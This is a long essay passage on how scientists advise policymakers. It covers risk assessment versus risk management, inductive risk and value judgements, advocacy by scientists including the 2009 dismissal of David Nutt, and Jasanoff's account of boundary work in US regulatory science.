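The best-known official statement of this position is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). By the early 1980s people were challenging federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances, and an industry council wanted a separate science panel. Congress asked for a study, and the resulting report distinguished risk assessment, which uses the available facts to define the health effects of an exposure, from risk management, which chooses among possible regulations by weighing health effects, costs and politics.

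An assessment turns the science arbiter's role into a procedure with up to four steps. For a solvent, the assessors would ask whether it causes cancer, how the chance of cancer rises with the dose, and how much of it people take in. They would then combine the answers to estimate how many people are likely to fall ill and how uncertain that estimate is. The managers decide whether to ban the solvent, put a warning on the tin or do nothing.

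The study is famous for separating the two activities, but its committee wanted only a "clear conceptual distinction" between them, with written assessments that outside scientists could review. It advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation because they would respond more slowly to what regulators needed, and because the move would not address what the committee considered the basic problem, a lack of knowledge.

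The committee also did not think that assessment was purely scientific. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high dose of the solvent gives tumours to an extra 20 rats in every 100, and that people take in a thousandth of that dose. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, and people respond as rats do, the extra risk is 2 in 10,000, or 200 cases among a million people. If there is a safe level and people are below it, the solvent will cause no cases. The experiment can't show which is right, because nobody gave the rats such a low dose. The assessors still have to choose a curve for risk at low doses, and the committee accepted that such a choice may involve policy as well as scientific judgement. It called these choices "risk assessment policy".

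Its remedy was a set of guidelines that would fix such choices in advance for every chemical, with some flexibility for unusual evidence. An independent scientific board would draft the guidelines, and the regulatory agencies would adopt and follow them. This is a clever repair to the arbiter's role, because an assessor who draws a straight line when the guidelines require one is following an accountable agency's published rule rather than a private preference. But it also concedes that an assessment contains values, and only moves the choice of those values from the assessor to the board and the agencies.

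### A court for scientific disputes

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had a more ambitious plan, which *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces to a 1967 article. In it, he proposed an institution that would separate the scientific part of a public question from the moral and political part, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish its findings. He later added cross-examination. In what journalists called the science court, scientists on each side would argue before a panel of scientist-judges from neighbouring fields, who would rule on the facts and say nothing about policy.

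President Ford's administration set up a task force, which published a design for the court in 1976, and about 250 people came to a meeting in Virginia to discuss it. Critics objected that adversaries try to win, which is a poor way to find the truth, and that people would treat the court's rulings as final. The physicist Barry Casper made the deeper objection that choosing which factual questions to ask already involves political judgement. Leaders of 28 scientific organisations still endorsed a trial run. Then Jimmy Carter became president, and his administration had other priorities. The Food and Drug Administration put a dispute over the sweetener aspartame before a court-like board in 1980, but nobody ever fully tested Kantrowitz's design.

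The science court was tried on a small scale. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes a dispute in New York State over whether the fields around high-voltage power lines harm health. Scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings over three years but had almost never dealt with each other directly. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had served on the task force, asked two opponents of the lines to list their factual claims and sent the list to the other side, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The opponents rewrote the list, and the other side thought it much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual questions could be isolated. Kantrowitz ran similar hearings at universities on the leaking chemicals at Love Canal and on missile defence.

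Mazur concluded from these trials that separating facts from policy is easy in practice, whatever philosophers may say, and that opposing experts disagree about fewer facts than they expect. The sample is small, and Mazur had helped to develop the idea, but the results are good evidence that rivals can agree on a body of facts. They support the court itself less well, because the available data could never resolve the disagreements that remained, and Mazur decided that a referee could replace the judges. Although the procedure excluded politics, people had political reasons for wanting it, since the side losing the policy fight was always eager to take part and the winning side had to be persuaded.

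The trials did not resolve Casper's objection either. Mazur's example of a plain factual question is "Did the chemicals that leaked from Love Canal cause morbidity in the neighboring population?" A resident might prefer to ask whether anyone has shown that the houses are safe. Both questions are factual, and when the data are thin the honest answer to each may be no. But a "no" to Mazur's question sounds like a reason to stay, while a "no" to the resident's question sounds like a reason to leave.

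### Questions beyond the reach of science

Mazur's leftover disagreements resemble what Weinberg had called "trans-science", questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. Weinberg's first example was low-level radiation. Experiments had shown that a dose of 30 roentgens doubles the rate of mutation in mice. Regulators then accepted a dose of close to 150 millirems for the public, about a two-hundredth as much. If the increase is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems raises the mutation rate by half of one per cent. Chance variation easily hides an effect that small. Weinberg reported that testing for it directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

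Another example was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can estimate it from the failure rates of the parts, at say one in 10 million per reactor per year, but they can't prove that they have thought of every way for a reactor to fail. Weinberg imagined testing the figure directly by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. If the figure were right, even that would produce only one accident on average, which is little data for estimating a rate.

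Weinberg also included predictions of how a particular person will behave, and questions of value, such as which branch of physics deserves more money. A letter to the journal that published the essay, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that this mixed up questions that science can never answer with questions that it can't answer yet. The distinction matters to an arbiter. No experiment can determine how much physics is worth, but time and money may make it possible to answer questions of the second kind, or make them less urgent, as when engineers built reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed.

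Weinberg argued that scientists have a duty to make clear where science ends, and that the quarrel over low-level radiation would have been far more sensible if both sides had admitted from the start that they were past that point. A science arbiter can accept this duty without giving anything up, since "nobody knows" is a good answer to a factual question. But that answer is not much use to an official who has to license a reactor this year, and it is seldom the whole truth, because scientists usually know something. The arbiter then has to decide how much evidence is enough to say "it's safe" instead of "we don't know".

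### The cost of being wrong

The best-known argument against value-free science concerns the decision to accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He set aside the familiar complaints that scientists choose their topics according to their values and have prejudices, to which a defender of pure science can reply that choosing a topic comes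 before the science and that prejudice is a lapse from it.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Suppose that missing a real danger causes a loss of M and a false alarm causes a loss of F. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Treating it as real has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)F, and ignoring it has an expected loss of *p*M. Treating the danger as real is therefore better when *p*M > (1 − *p*)F, or equivalently when *p* > F/(F + M).

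Suppose scientists put the probability that a food additive causes cancer at 5%, and withdrawing it needlessly would cost £10 million. One official values the illness and death it might cause at £990 million. Her threshold for withdrawing it is a probability of 10/(10 + 990), or 1%, so she should withdraw it. Her expected loss is £9.5 million if she does and £49.5 million if she doesn't. A second official values the same harm at £40 million. His threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, so he should leave the additive alone. His expected loss is £2 million if he does and £9.5 million if he withdraws it.

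The two officials agree about every scientific fact. If they ask a scientist "Is it dangerous?" and insist on a yes or a no, the scientist cannot answer without siding with one of them. Scientists often require a result to pass a test at the 5% level, but following this custom doesn't solve the problem. It limits how often they raise an alarm when there is nothing to find, without taking account of how bad a false alarm or a missed danger would be in the case at hand. Rudner quoted an admission in a statistics textbook that the usual levels had become established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

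Rudner was mostly concerned with the last step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) found the same kind of judgement at a much earlier stage, in studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. The reading notes *Douglas on choices and values in science* summarise one case, in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over more than a decade, three groups of experts reached different results from the same slides because they had different standards for what counted as a cancerous growth. Counting the doubtful cases leads to more false alarms, while leaving them out means missing more cancers. The data already reflect this choice before anyone uses them to advise a minister.

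The harm a mistake would do can be a reason to ask for more or less evidence, but it is not itself evidence, so scientists still may not report whatever they would like to be true. The difficulty also arises in good, mature science. Douglas (2009) points out in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* that a gap between evidence and theory remains even in the sciences that make the most reliable predictions.

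### Reporting the probability instead

The obvious reply is that the scientist in the example should have reported only the 5% figure. The classic version of this reply is Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should assign probabilities to them and let other people act on those probabilities.

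Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If the scientist simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, both must rely on the same verdict, although the consequences of a mistake are very different. Being as cautious as possible doesn't solve this, since a standard strict enough for children is too strict for monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch contains live virus, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use it. Suppose the probability is 5%, and the doctor will accept a risk of up to 1% and the vet up to 20%. The vet can then use the batch while the doctor waits for another.

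This is a strong argument, and it supports the pure scientist even better than the arbiter. Somebody who publishes a general finding can't know who will use it or what harm their mistakes will do, so has no single set of harms to weigh. Jeffrey acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, that using them would be hard in practice, and that books on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

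Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He thought it changed nothing, because a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that sort either. He seems to be right about the logic, since people can be fairly confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence.

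But advisers also have to report a number, and to get it they must decide when to stop collecting data, which studies to trust and which curve to draw. Suppose the strict reading of the liver slides gives a probability of 3% and the inclusive reading gives 8%, and the agency's threshold is 5%. The decision then depends on how cautiously the scientists read the slides, although everybody believes that the agency made the value judgement by applying its threshold. This version of the rejoinder is much harder to answer than Rudner's. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's reasoning, but defends his conclusion for people who advise on policy, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. An adviser who has to express vague knowledge as a single figure, or as a colour on a warning map, will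 have to round it up or down.

### Betz's hedged claims

Betz replies that advisers need not report a single figure. They can work with a range of readings if the slides are ambiguous, and repeat the calculation with both curves if two fit the data, or with different significance levels. They can state any remaining assumption as a condition, as in "if people respond as rats do, then ...". A scientist who says this asserts only the conditional, without vouching for the assumption. Betz thinks the IPCC already works much like this. On his reading of its guidance, authors who can't agree on a quantity's range should try to give only its order of magnitude.

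The method can work well. Suppose scientists carefully estimate the probability that the food additive is dangerous at between 2% and 15%, depending on how they read the slides and which curve they use. An official whose threshold for withdrawing it is 1% should do so even if the lowest estimate is right, and an official whose threshold is 20% should leave it on the market even if the highest is right. Both can decide without the scientists choosing between the readings.

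Douglas, whom Betz quotes, replies that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding this further uncertainty is too small to matter is a moral judgement about the consequences. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns. Nobody weighs the consequences of error before relying on facts like that, and continuing to doubt them would be unreasonable.

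Betz is probably right that a sufficiently weak claim escapes the problem, but it may have to be too weak to be useful. An official whose threshold is 10% can't make a decision from a range of 2% to 15%, and will ask which end to believe. A range of 0% to 100% would be beyond all doubt but would help no one. Advisers also can't list every assumption behind a number, so they have to judge which ones matter enough to mention. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims and does not avoid the difficulty. Betz acknowledges the worry that governments may ignore very careful advice, or make worse decisions because of it, but notes that the critics who raise it offer no detailed evidence. That is fair, though the mayor at Grand Forks who wanted one number is some evidence for their view.

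### How much of the arbiter's role survives

According to Brown, most philosophers who work on the subject reject the value-free ideal, though this is not a settled consensus. Stamenkovic (2024) observes that the field has given values from outside science more and more influence over every phase of research. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede that critics have refuted some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but maintain that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

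Even if scientists can't avoid some value judgements in their work, that is not a reason for advisers to start recommending policies. A scientist who has to make a small judgement about doubtful slides has no more authority than before on whether to ban an additive. The democratic argument may even become stronger, because if values enter the work unnoticed, there is more reason to disclose them and return as many of these judgements as possible to officials.

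The threshold formula also shows when the values involved in scientists' choices about slides and curves can't change the decision. If everyone's threshold is between 1% and 20%, and every reasonable way of doing the science gives a probability above 30%, everyone should treat the danger as real. If every reasonable method gives less than 0.5%, no one should. This is why an arbiter does well in tornado politics, and it fits Mazur's remark that values do no damage when all sides share them or when they are too subtle to affect a practical decision. The arbiter gets into difficulty when the estimates fall within the range of thresholds, as a 5% estimate does here.

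Even then, an arbiter has an advantage over the pure scientist because the arbiter knows who is asking. Before counting any lesions, the arbiter can ask the official which mistake would be worse and by roughly how much, then follow that instruction or a published guideline and say so in the report. Some officials will refuse to answer, because newspapers will report it if a minister states how many cancers would justify withdrawing a product. In that case the arbiter can still give the range and explain which assumptions produce each end of it. But an arbiter can no longer honestly say, without qualification, that science has found the product safe.

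The arbiter's role is also hard to keep to. In Pannell Discussions, David Pannell warns that an arbiter can easily slip into advocacy without meaning to, and he admits that he has moved between all four of Pielke's roles while hardly aware of it. Even with better statistics, an arbiter answers only the questions that officials ask, so one who sees a danger they have not asked about must either keep quiet or step outside the role.

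## The case for open advocacy

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Few officials had any reason to ask about spray cans. Rowland campaigned against the chemicals before anyone knew for certain what the damage would be, because he thought the possible consequences were "severe enough that one should not sit back and watch".

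In *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists* (2009), the philosopher Nelson and the ecologist Vucetich reviewed the arguments for and against advocacy, and quoted Rowland. They rewrote each argument as a list of premises to see which premise failed. They found that most of the arguments on both sides failed, but Rowland's did fairly well. Rowland argued that if silence could lead to great social harm, and all citizens should speak out against such harm as best they can, then scientists should too. Their duty is probably stronger than most people's, because they understand the danger better.

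This duty to warn makes uncertainty a reason to speak, by the same logic as for the suspect food additive. But a scientist who also recommends a ban needs a further argument, because a warning doesn't have to include a recommendation. Rowland could have warned governments about the ozone layer and left them to decide what to do about spray cans.

### Citizenship and silence

Nelson and Vucetich base the case for advocacy on citizenship. They argue that good citizens promote what they have good reason to think is right and oppose what they have good reason to think is wrong. Scientists are citizens first, and their knowledge is unusually useful for judging policies. Scientists should therefore advocate unless the damage to their scientific work would outweigh the benefit to society, which Nelson and Vucetich think seldom happens.

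This is a strong argument that scientists have a right to advocate. A biologist who studies salmon has as much right to campaign about a dam as the farmers who use its water, and it would be odd if only the person who knew most about the fish had to keep quiet. The argument is less convincing as a case that scientists have a duty to advocate. Nelson and Vucetich call it uncontroversial that good citizens must advocate to the best of their ability, but plenty of good citizens vote and otherwise leave politics alone. People also accept limits on their politics when they take certain jobs, as judges and civil servants do, and chairing a government committee is more like being a civil servant than being a professor is.

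Scientists can't assume they have no influence just because they say nothing. If nobody objects to a dam, it stays. Nelson and Vucetich make a stronger claim, that scientists who refuse to advocate usually end up supporting whatever policy the most powerful people already favour. They compare neutrality about environmental damage to neutrality about child abuse. The comparison goes too far, because nearly everyone opposes child abuse, while people who agree on every fact about a dam may still disagree about removing it. Scientists also can't speak up about every issue, so silence on one doesn't amount to endorsing the outcome.

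Scientists who stick to the facts may still end up taking sides in politics. In 2005 the climate scientist Michael Mann gave an interview to the American magazine Mother Jones for an issue that presented climate politics as a fight between environmentalists and sceptics. Pielke (2005), in *More on Real Climate as Honest Broker*, judged that Mann mostly did a very nice job of sticking to the science, but that he was taking sides by speaking in that setting. Another climate scientist complained to Pielke that researchers were apparently either ignorant of their own motives or hiding them. The complaint is fair, and it gives scientists a reason to declare their preferences so that nobody has to guess at them.

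### Keeping preferences out of the science

The fisheries biologist Robert Lackey takes the opposing view. In *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy*, Lackey (2007) writes that scientists have an obligation to inform policy, but that it is inappropriate for them to advocate the policies they prefer. Scientists can estimate how many more salmon would survive without a dam, but an estimate alone cannot settle whether the dam should be removed.

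Lackey mainly objects to what he calls normative science, which has a policy preference built into it, usually unstated. A scientist who describes a forest as "degraded" by logging favors the spotted owl over white-crowned sparrows and black-tailed deer, whose habitat clear-cutting improves. A "healthy" ecosystem could be a malarial swamp or the rice paddy that replaced it. Lackey wants scientists to write "change", "increase" and "decrease" instead.

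This is good practical advice, but it isn't enough to keep preferences out. Lackey himself complains that biologists often measure biodiversity by counting only native species. An editor can strike out "degraded", but the preference for native species would remain in the biodiversity index, where it is harder to see. If a biologist openly wants to protect native species, readers can at least take that preference into account.

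The two sides are closer than they first appear, since both reject concealed advocacy. By the end of his essay, Lackey allows scientists to advocate if they make clear to everyone involved that they have left the scientific role and accept that their values count for no more than other people's. Nelson and Vucetich want advocates to set out their premises and use only arguments they believe are sound. Part of the disagreement is over what "advocacy" means, because Nelson and Vucetich count even assessing a policy as advocacy. That definition makes Pielke's honest broker an advocate, and it helps explain why they find advocacy nearly unavoidable.

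### Lindblom's thoughtful partisan

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought it was a mistake to expect neutral analysis. As Taylor Dotson explains in an essay for the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), Lindblom held that no expert has the time, information or value-free viewpoint to work out what is in the public interest, and that all analysis serves somebody. Lindblom's alternative was the thoughtful partisan, an analyst who admits to serving some interests more than others but uses the analysis to help solve a problem that opponents share.

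In the salmon example, Pielke's issue advocate says the dam should be removed and uses the science to rule out the alternatives. His honest broker lists removal, fish ladders, different water releases and doing nothing, with the likely results of each, and shows no preference. A thoughtful partisan tells everyone that he or she wants more salmon, then talks with the farmers and the power company to find out which changes they could accept. The result might be a second-best scheme that no one had listed.

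This argument draws on what Lindblom called mutual adjustment. Groups form coalitions, break them and revise their demands, and policies come out of these dealings, sometimes without an official making an authoritative decision. Dotson's best example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Firms in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals. The fees alone might tempt them to hide what they use or switch to something equally dangerous but less well known, so the institute's scientists help them find safer substitutes at a reasonable cost. The scientists can do this without first proving exactly how harmful each chemical is, and firms that might have fought a ban have a reason to cooperate.

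The role suits problems for which a cheap substitute might exist. It is less useful for abortion, where each side may regard the other's second-best as a wrong. Dotson also concedes that it tends to produce small steps. It requires a good deal of trust, because opponents have to believe that a declared partisan is reporting the costs of each scheme accurately. But it fills a gap in Pielke's framework, where an adviser who has a preference can apparently only push for it or set it aside.

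### The dismissal of David Nutt

The British psychiatrist David Nutt tested how far an official adviser may go in open advocacy. He chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the home secretary on how to classify illegal drugs. At the time, possession carried up to seven years in prison for a class A drug, five for class B and two for class C.

The council and the government had disagreed twice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, where it had been since 2004, but the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up to class B. The council then recommended moving ecstasy down from class A to class B, and the government refused. In February 2009 Smith made Nutt apologise for an article that compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. The government's chief scientific adviser wrote to Smith expressing concern about her criticism of Nutt,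 according to a government statement quoted by the Labour MP Jones (2009) in *Scientific Advice and Government*.

That July Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London, and an edited version, *Estimating drug harms* (Nutt, 2009), came out on 29 October. In it he ranked 20 substances by the harm they do, with alcohol fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis eleventh and ecstasy eighteenth. Cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times as likely as others to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely to get lung cancer. Nutt said that preventing one episode of schizophrenia would require stopping about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis. He also said that the scientists had "won the intellectual argument" on ecstasy but not the decision.

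Nutt also criticised Smith's reason for reclassifying cannabis. She had said that the government must err on the side of caution where there was doubt about the harm, and that she was "not prepared to wait and see". Nutt replied that this precautionary principle misleads people and probably devalues evidence. His example was the MMR vaccine, which parents avoided as a precaution because of a scare based on false science. Children then suffered lung and brain damage from measles.

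Smith reasoned almost exactly as Rowland had. Both thought a possible harm was bad enough to justify acting before the evidence was in. Nutt had good grounds for thinking the precaution excessive in this case, but winning the argument about harm did not settle how much caution to exercise, which is not a question about pharmacology. The ranking also involved value judgments. It averaged scores for nine kinds of harm, and Nutt said the council had not yet agreed on weights for them, though he thought it might do so with the public's help.

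On 30 October Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, dismissed Nutt. Johnson wrote to The Guardian that Nutt had lost his job because "he cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy", not because of his views. *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) reported both the letter and Nutt's answer. Nutt said his remit was to help the government and Parliament do the right thing for public health, and that if he and his council thought the government was unclear about how toxic certain drugs were, it was his job to say so. He asked what kind of independence a committee had if the home secretary could sack any of its members on a whim.

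In the Commons, Johnson said that the chair's role was to advise rather than criticise, and complained that Nutt had started a debate in the national media without telling the Home Office. The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson* reports that the Conservative opposition supported the dismissal. Nutt said he had discussed the lecture with the Home Office beforehand. Both men may have been right, since Nutt gave the lecture in July and it was published in October.

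They also disagreed about whom Nutt had been speaking for. Johnson wrote in his dismissal letter that a chair could not avoid appearing to implicate the council. Richard Garside, whose research centre had hosted the lecture, replied in an *Open letter to the Home Secretary* that Nutt had spoken as a professor at Imperial College and had never given the impression of speaking for the council. The published paper describes him as a professor, but in it Nutt repeatedly uses "we" when describing the council's work and conclusions, so a reader might easily have been confused.

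The chemist Les King and Marion Walker of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society resigned from the council at once. Three more members, John Marsden, Simon Campbell and Ian Ragan, resigned after a meeting with Johnson on 10 November, bringing the total to five of the council's 31 members.

### The principles of 2010

Twenty-eight senior scientists drew up principles for the treatment of independent advice and asked the government to adopt them. David King, the former chief scientific adviser, refused to sign. King told Corbyn, in *Government seeks to patch up relations with scientists* (2009), that advisers should make their views public but not explicitly criticise ministers for rejecting them. He said of ministers, "They have been elected, we have not."

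The government published its own version in March 2010. It dropped a request in an earlier draft that advisers and government "work together to reach a shared position", which would have given ministers a say in the advice. The final text kept a clause telling both sides not to undermine mutual trust, although more than 40 eminent scientists had objected that this was subjective. The science minister, Lord Drayson, said that anyone dismissing an adviser would have to identify the breach clearly (Corbyn, *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*, 2010).

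Under the UK government's principles, independent advisers may publish their research and talk to the media without permission, but should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. The government should not reject advice before it is published, and a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the chair first. The principles do not cover departmental chief scientific advisers or other civil servants, who have their own codes.

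In *David Nutt comments on 'Principles on scientific advice to Government'*, Nutt said he thought his comments would now be acceptable and asked the government to confirm it. He seems to have been mostly right. The principles let advisers repeat their advice in public, and when Polly Taylor later resigned from the council as well, she wrote in her letter that the lecture had repeated the council's own advice on cannabis and ecstasy. The principles don't mention campaigning, however, and an adviser who spent months attacking a minister's decision could still breach the clause on trust, so Johnson's rule survives in a vaguer form. The Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009) had asked for the principles to go into the Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for ministers, but Drayson had no authority to put them there.

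### Judgment, authority and access

Advocates may come to misjudge the evidence, because having argued for a policy in public gives them a reason to welcome findings that support it and look for flaws in the rest. Nelson and Vucetich reply that scientists can take a position and still be impartial. A judge cares about justice and rules for one side, but is impartial if he or she would change the ruling when shown a mistake. In their view, Linus Pauling, the Nobel prizewinner who promoted vitamin C as a cure-all, lost credibility because his claim was unwarranted, not because he advocated it.

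But advocacy may help keep a good scientist attached to an unwarranted claim, as it seems to have done with Pauling. A judge also hears both sides before ruling and doesn't campaign for the verdict afterwards. The better reply is that scientists have preferences whether or not they announce them, and critics can see where to look when they do. Critics could examine Nutt's evidence, and it held up reasonably well. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, agreed that cannabis was less harmful than cigarettes and alcohol and called the evidence "absolutely clear cut", though he would not say whether Johnson had been right to dismiss Nutt (*Scientific adviser backs sacked drug 'tsar'*).

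Another objection is that advocates use the authority of their expertise on questions it doesn't cover. People listen to a pharmacologist on drug laws because pharmacologists know about drugs, and may not notice when the subject changes to how much risk a free society should allow. Nelson and Vucetich discuss a proposal that scientists should advocate only as ordinary citizens, without using their professional influence. They say this is like asking philanthropists to support a cause without using their money. The comparison does little to support their argument, because many people think money already has too much influence on politics, and some countries limit what the rich may spend on it.

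Their demand that advocates lay out their premises is a stronger answer. Nutt's argument would be roughly that cannabis does less harm than the drugs in class B, that a drug's class should depend only on the harm it does, and that cannabis therefore belongs in class C. Nutt had special authority only on the first premise, although he could support the second by pointing out that the 1971 act was meant to rank drugs by relative harm. Smith could accept the first premise and reject the second, and in effect did so by citing public perception and the needs of the police. Laying out the premises leaves the minister to decide whether harm alone should determine a drug's class. But newspapers seldom report the premises along with the conclusion.

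Finally, advisers who campaign do sometimes lose access to government. The council's access was worth having. By Johnson's count, the Home Office had accepted 20 of its 21 recommendations on cannabis and 11 of its 13 on ecstasy. A chair who thinks only about results might keep quiet about the three rejected recommendations to protect the 31 accepted ones. Nelson and Vucetich answer that an obligation remains even when meeting it has bad consequences, which will not persuade anyone who doubts the obligation. They do allow that the risk of offending a funder can justify caution in a particular case.

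A more practical reply is that the same person doesn't have to do both jobs. In January 2010 Nutt helped to set up the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which gave its findings straight to the public, while the official council carried on advising ministers. Requiring advisers to stay silent can also drive them away. In the Science Media Centre's *reaction to the sacking of David Nutt*, Colin Blakemore, a former head of the Medical Research Council, said he feared that the dismissal would discourage experts from offering their time. The think tank Civitas saw no grounds for that fear in *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009). The five resignations suggest that Blakemore's fear had some basis, though 25 of Nutt's colleagues were still on the council after the November meeting.

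## How advisory committees divide science from policy in Jasanoff's account

David Nutt and Alan Johnson both accepted that scientists advise and ministers decide, but they disagreed about where advice ended, and each drew the line where it gave his own side more to decide.

Both were doing boundary work, marking some questions as science and others as policy to settle who may decide them. In the American agencies Jasanoff studied, the committees whose advice lasted were not the ones that kept most strictly to science.

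### Drawing a line around science

Boundary work originally referred to scientists defending their own territory. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that every science has and nothing else does, such as Karl Popper's requirement that evidence could in principle refute a theory. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn asked instead how people separate science from non-science in practice, when a school sets its curriculum or a funder awards its grants. He found in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) that scientists describe science by picking whichever of its features best exclude a particular rival.

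Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and wanted more public money and more university teaching for science. The churches stood in his way, and so did the engineers, because many Britons believed that steam engines and telegraphs owed little to research. Tyndall called science practical and empirical when he contrasted it with religion, but when he contrasted it with engineering he called it theoretical and compared it to Homer's *Iliad*, which nobody expects to be useful. Gieryn doesn't think Tyndall was being dishonest, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasised whichever side helped him.

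From 1866 Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses, and argued that good policy needed more fundamental research. The engineers who also advised the board were content with what they already knew. The board sided with the engineers, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

Gieryn also describes how anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh shut out phrenology, whose followers claimed to read a person's character from bumps on the skull. George Combe, its leading advocate there, told audiences to test the claims by observing nature. The philosopher William Hamilton replied that an ignorant public could not judge, and challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. The university refused Combe its chair of logic, and he never got a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.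 The anatomists were protecting their jobs and authority, but they were also right about phrenology. When using Gieryn's idea against experts, it is easy to forget that a boundary can be in the right place even if somebody gains from it.

Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, applied the idea of boundary work to American regulation, where officials, companies and campaigners, as well as scientists, draw the line between science and policy. They do so because whether a question is called science or policy determines whether scientists or officials decide it. Much of this happens through the choice of words. *Boundary Work in Regulatory Controversies*, a Canadian graduate student's account of her research, gives several examples. The term "science policy", which a legal scholar introduced, implied that officials should decide the uncertain questions, whereas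 Weinberg's "trans-science" left open who should. Industry called for "peer review" of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) science because it expected outside scientists to treat it more favourably than the agency did. When a senior EPA official took a lenient view of formaldehyde, campaigners also called for peer review, by which they meant review by the agency's own staff.

The EPA once presented the same document as both policy and fact. In the 1970s it drew up principles for deciding which chemicals cause cancer. According to Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, when a pesticide maker asked the agency to submit the principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review, the agency stressed that they were policy. In the proceedings against that company's pesticides, however, it asked the judge to accept them as facts.

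### Regulatory science

Such manoeuvres are common partly because of the kind of science involved. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) contrasts ordinary research with regulatory science, which people produce or review to support a regulatory decision.

| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Original and significant findings | Findings that bear on policy |
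| **Usual product** | Published papers | Studies and analyses, often unpublished |
| **Timetable** | Open-ended | Legal deadlines and political pressure |
| **What to do with evidence** | Accept it, reject it or wait for more | Accept it or reject it |
| **Accountable to** | Other scientists | Congress, the courts and the news media |

Research science and regulatory science are ideal types, and much science has features of both. The most important difference is how people can respond to weak evidence. A researcher who doubts a result can wait for a better one, but a regulator who waits leaves the chemical on sale in the meantime.

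Research science is also better than regulatory science at catching mistakes, because other scientists build on a finding, and their own work tends to go wrong if the finding is wrong. As Jasanoff points out, a regulatory finding leads to a decision instead, and scientists do not go on to test it, so its acceptance depends on how the agency arrived at it. Opponents can challenge the choice of control group, or the curve for low doses, until what looked like a fact looks like a series of choices. American procedure encourages such challenges, since agencies have to show their reasoning in public and defend it in court.

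The EPA tried to protect itself by writing down more of its reasoning. It had seven cancer principles in 1972, when it acted against the insecticide DDT, and seventeen by 1975. In 1985 the White House science office listed thirty-one. The additions did not end the argument, and by the mid-1980s scientific positions on cancer risk divided along much the same lines as environmental politics. This counts against the National Research Council's 1983 proposal to fix such choices in advance through guidelines. The guidelines did at least let critics see what they were disagreeing with, which is useful even if it prolongs the disagreement.

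### Four reviews

Jasanoff compares four reviews by the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to find out which procedures work best with science of this kind. The reviews differ in whether outside scientists or the agency's staff assessed the risk first, and in whether the proceedings were more like a discussion or a trial, with one review for each combination.

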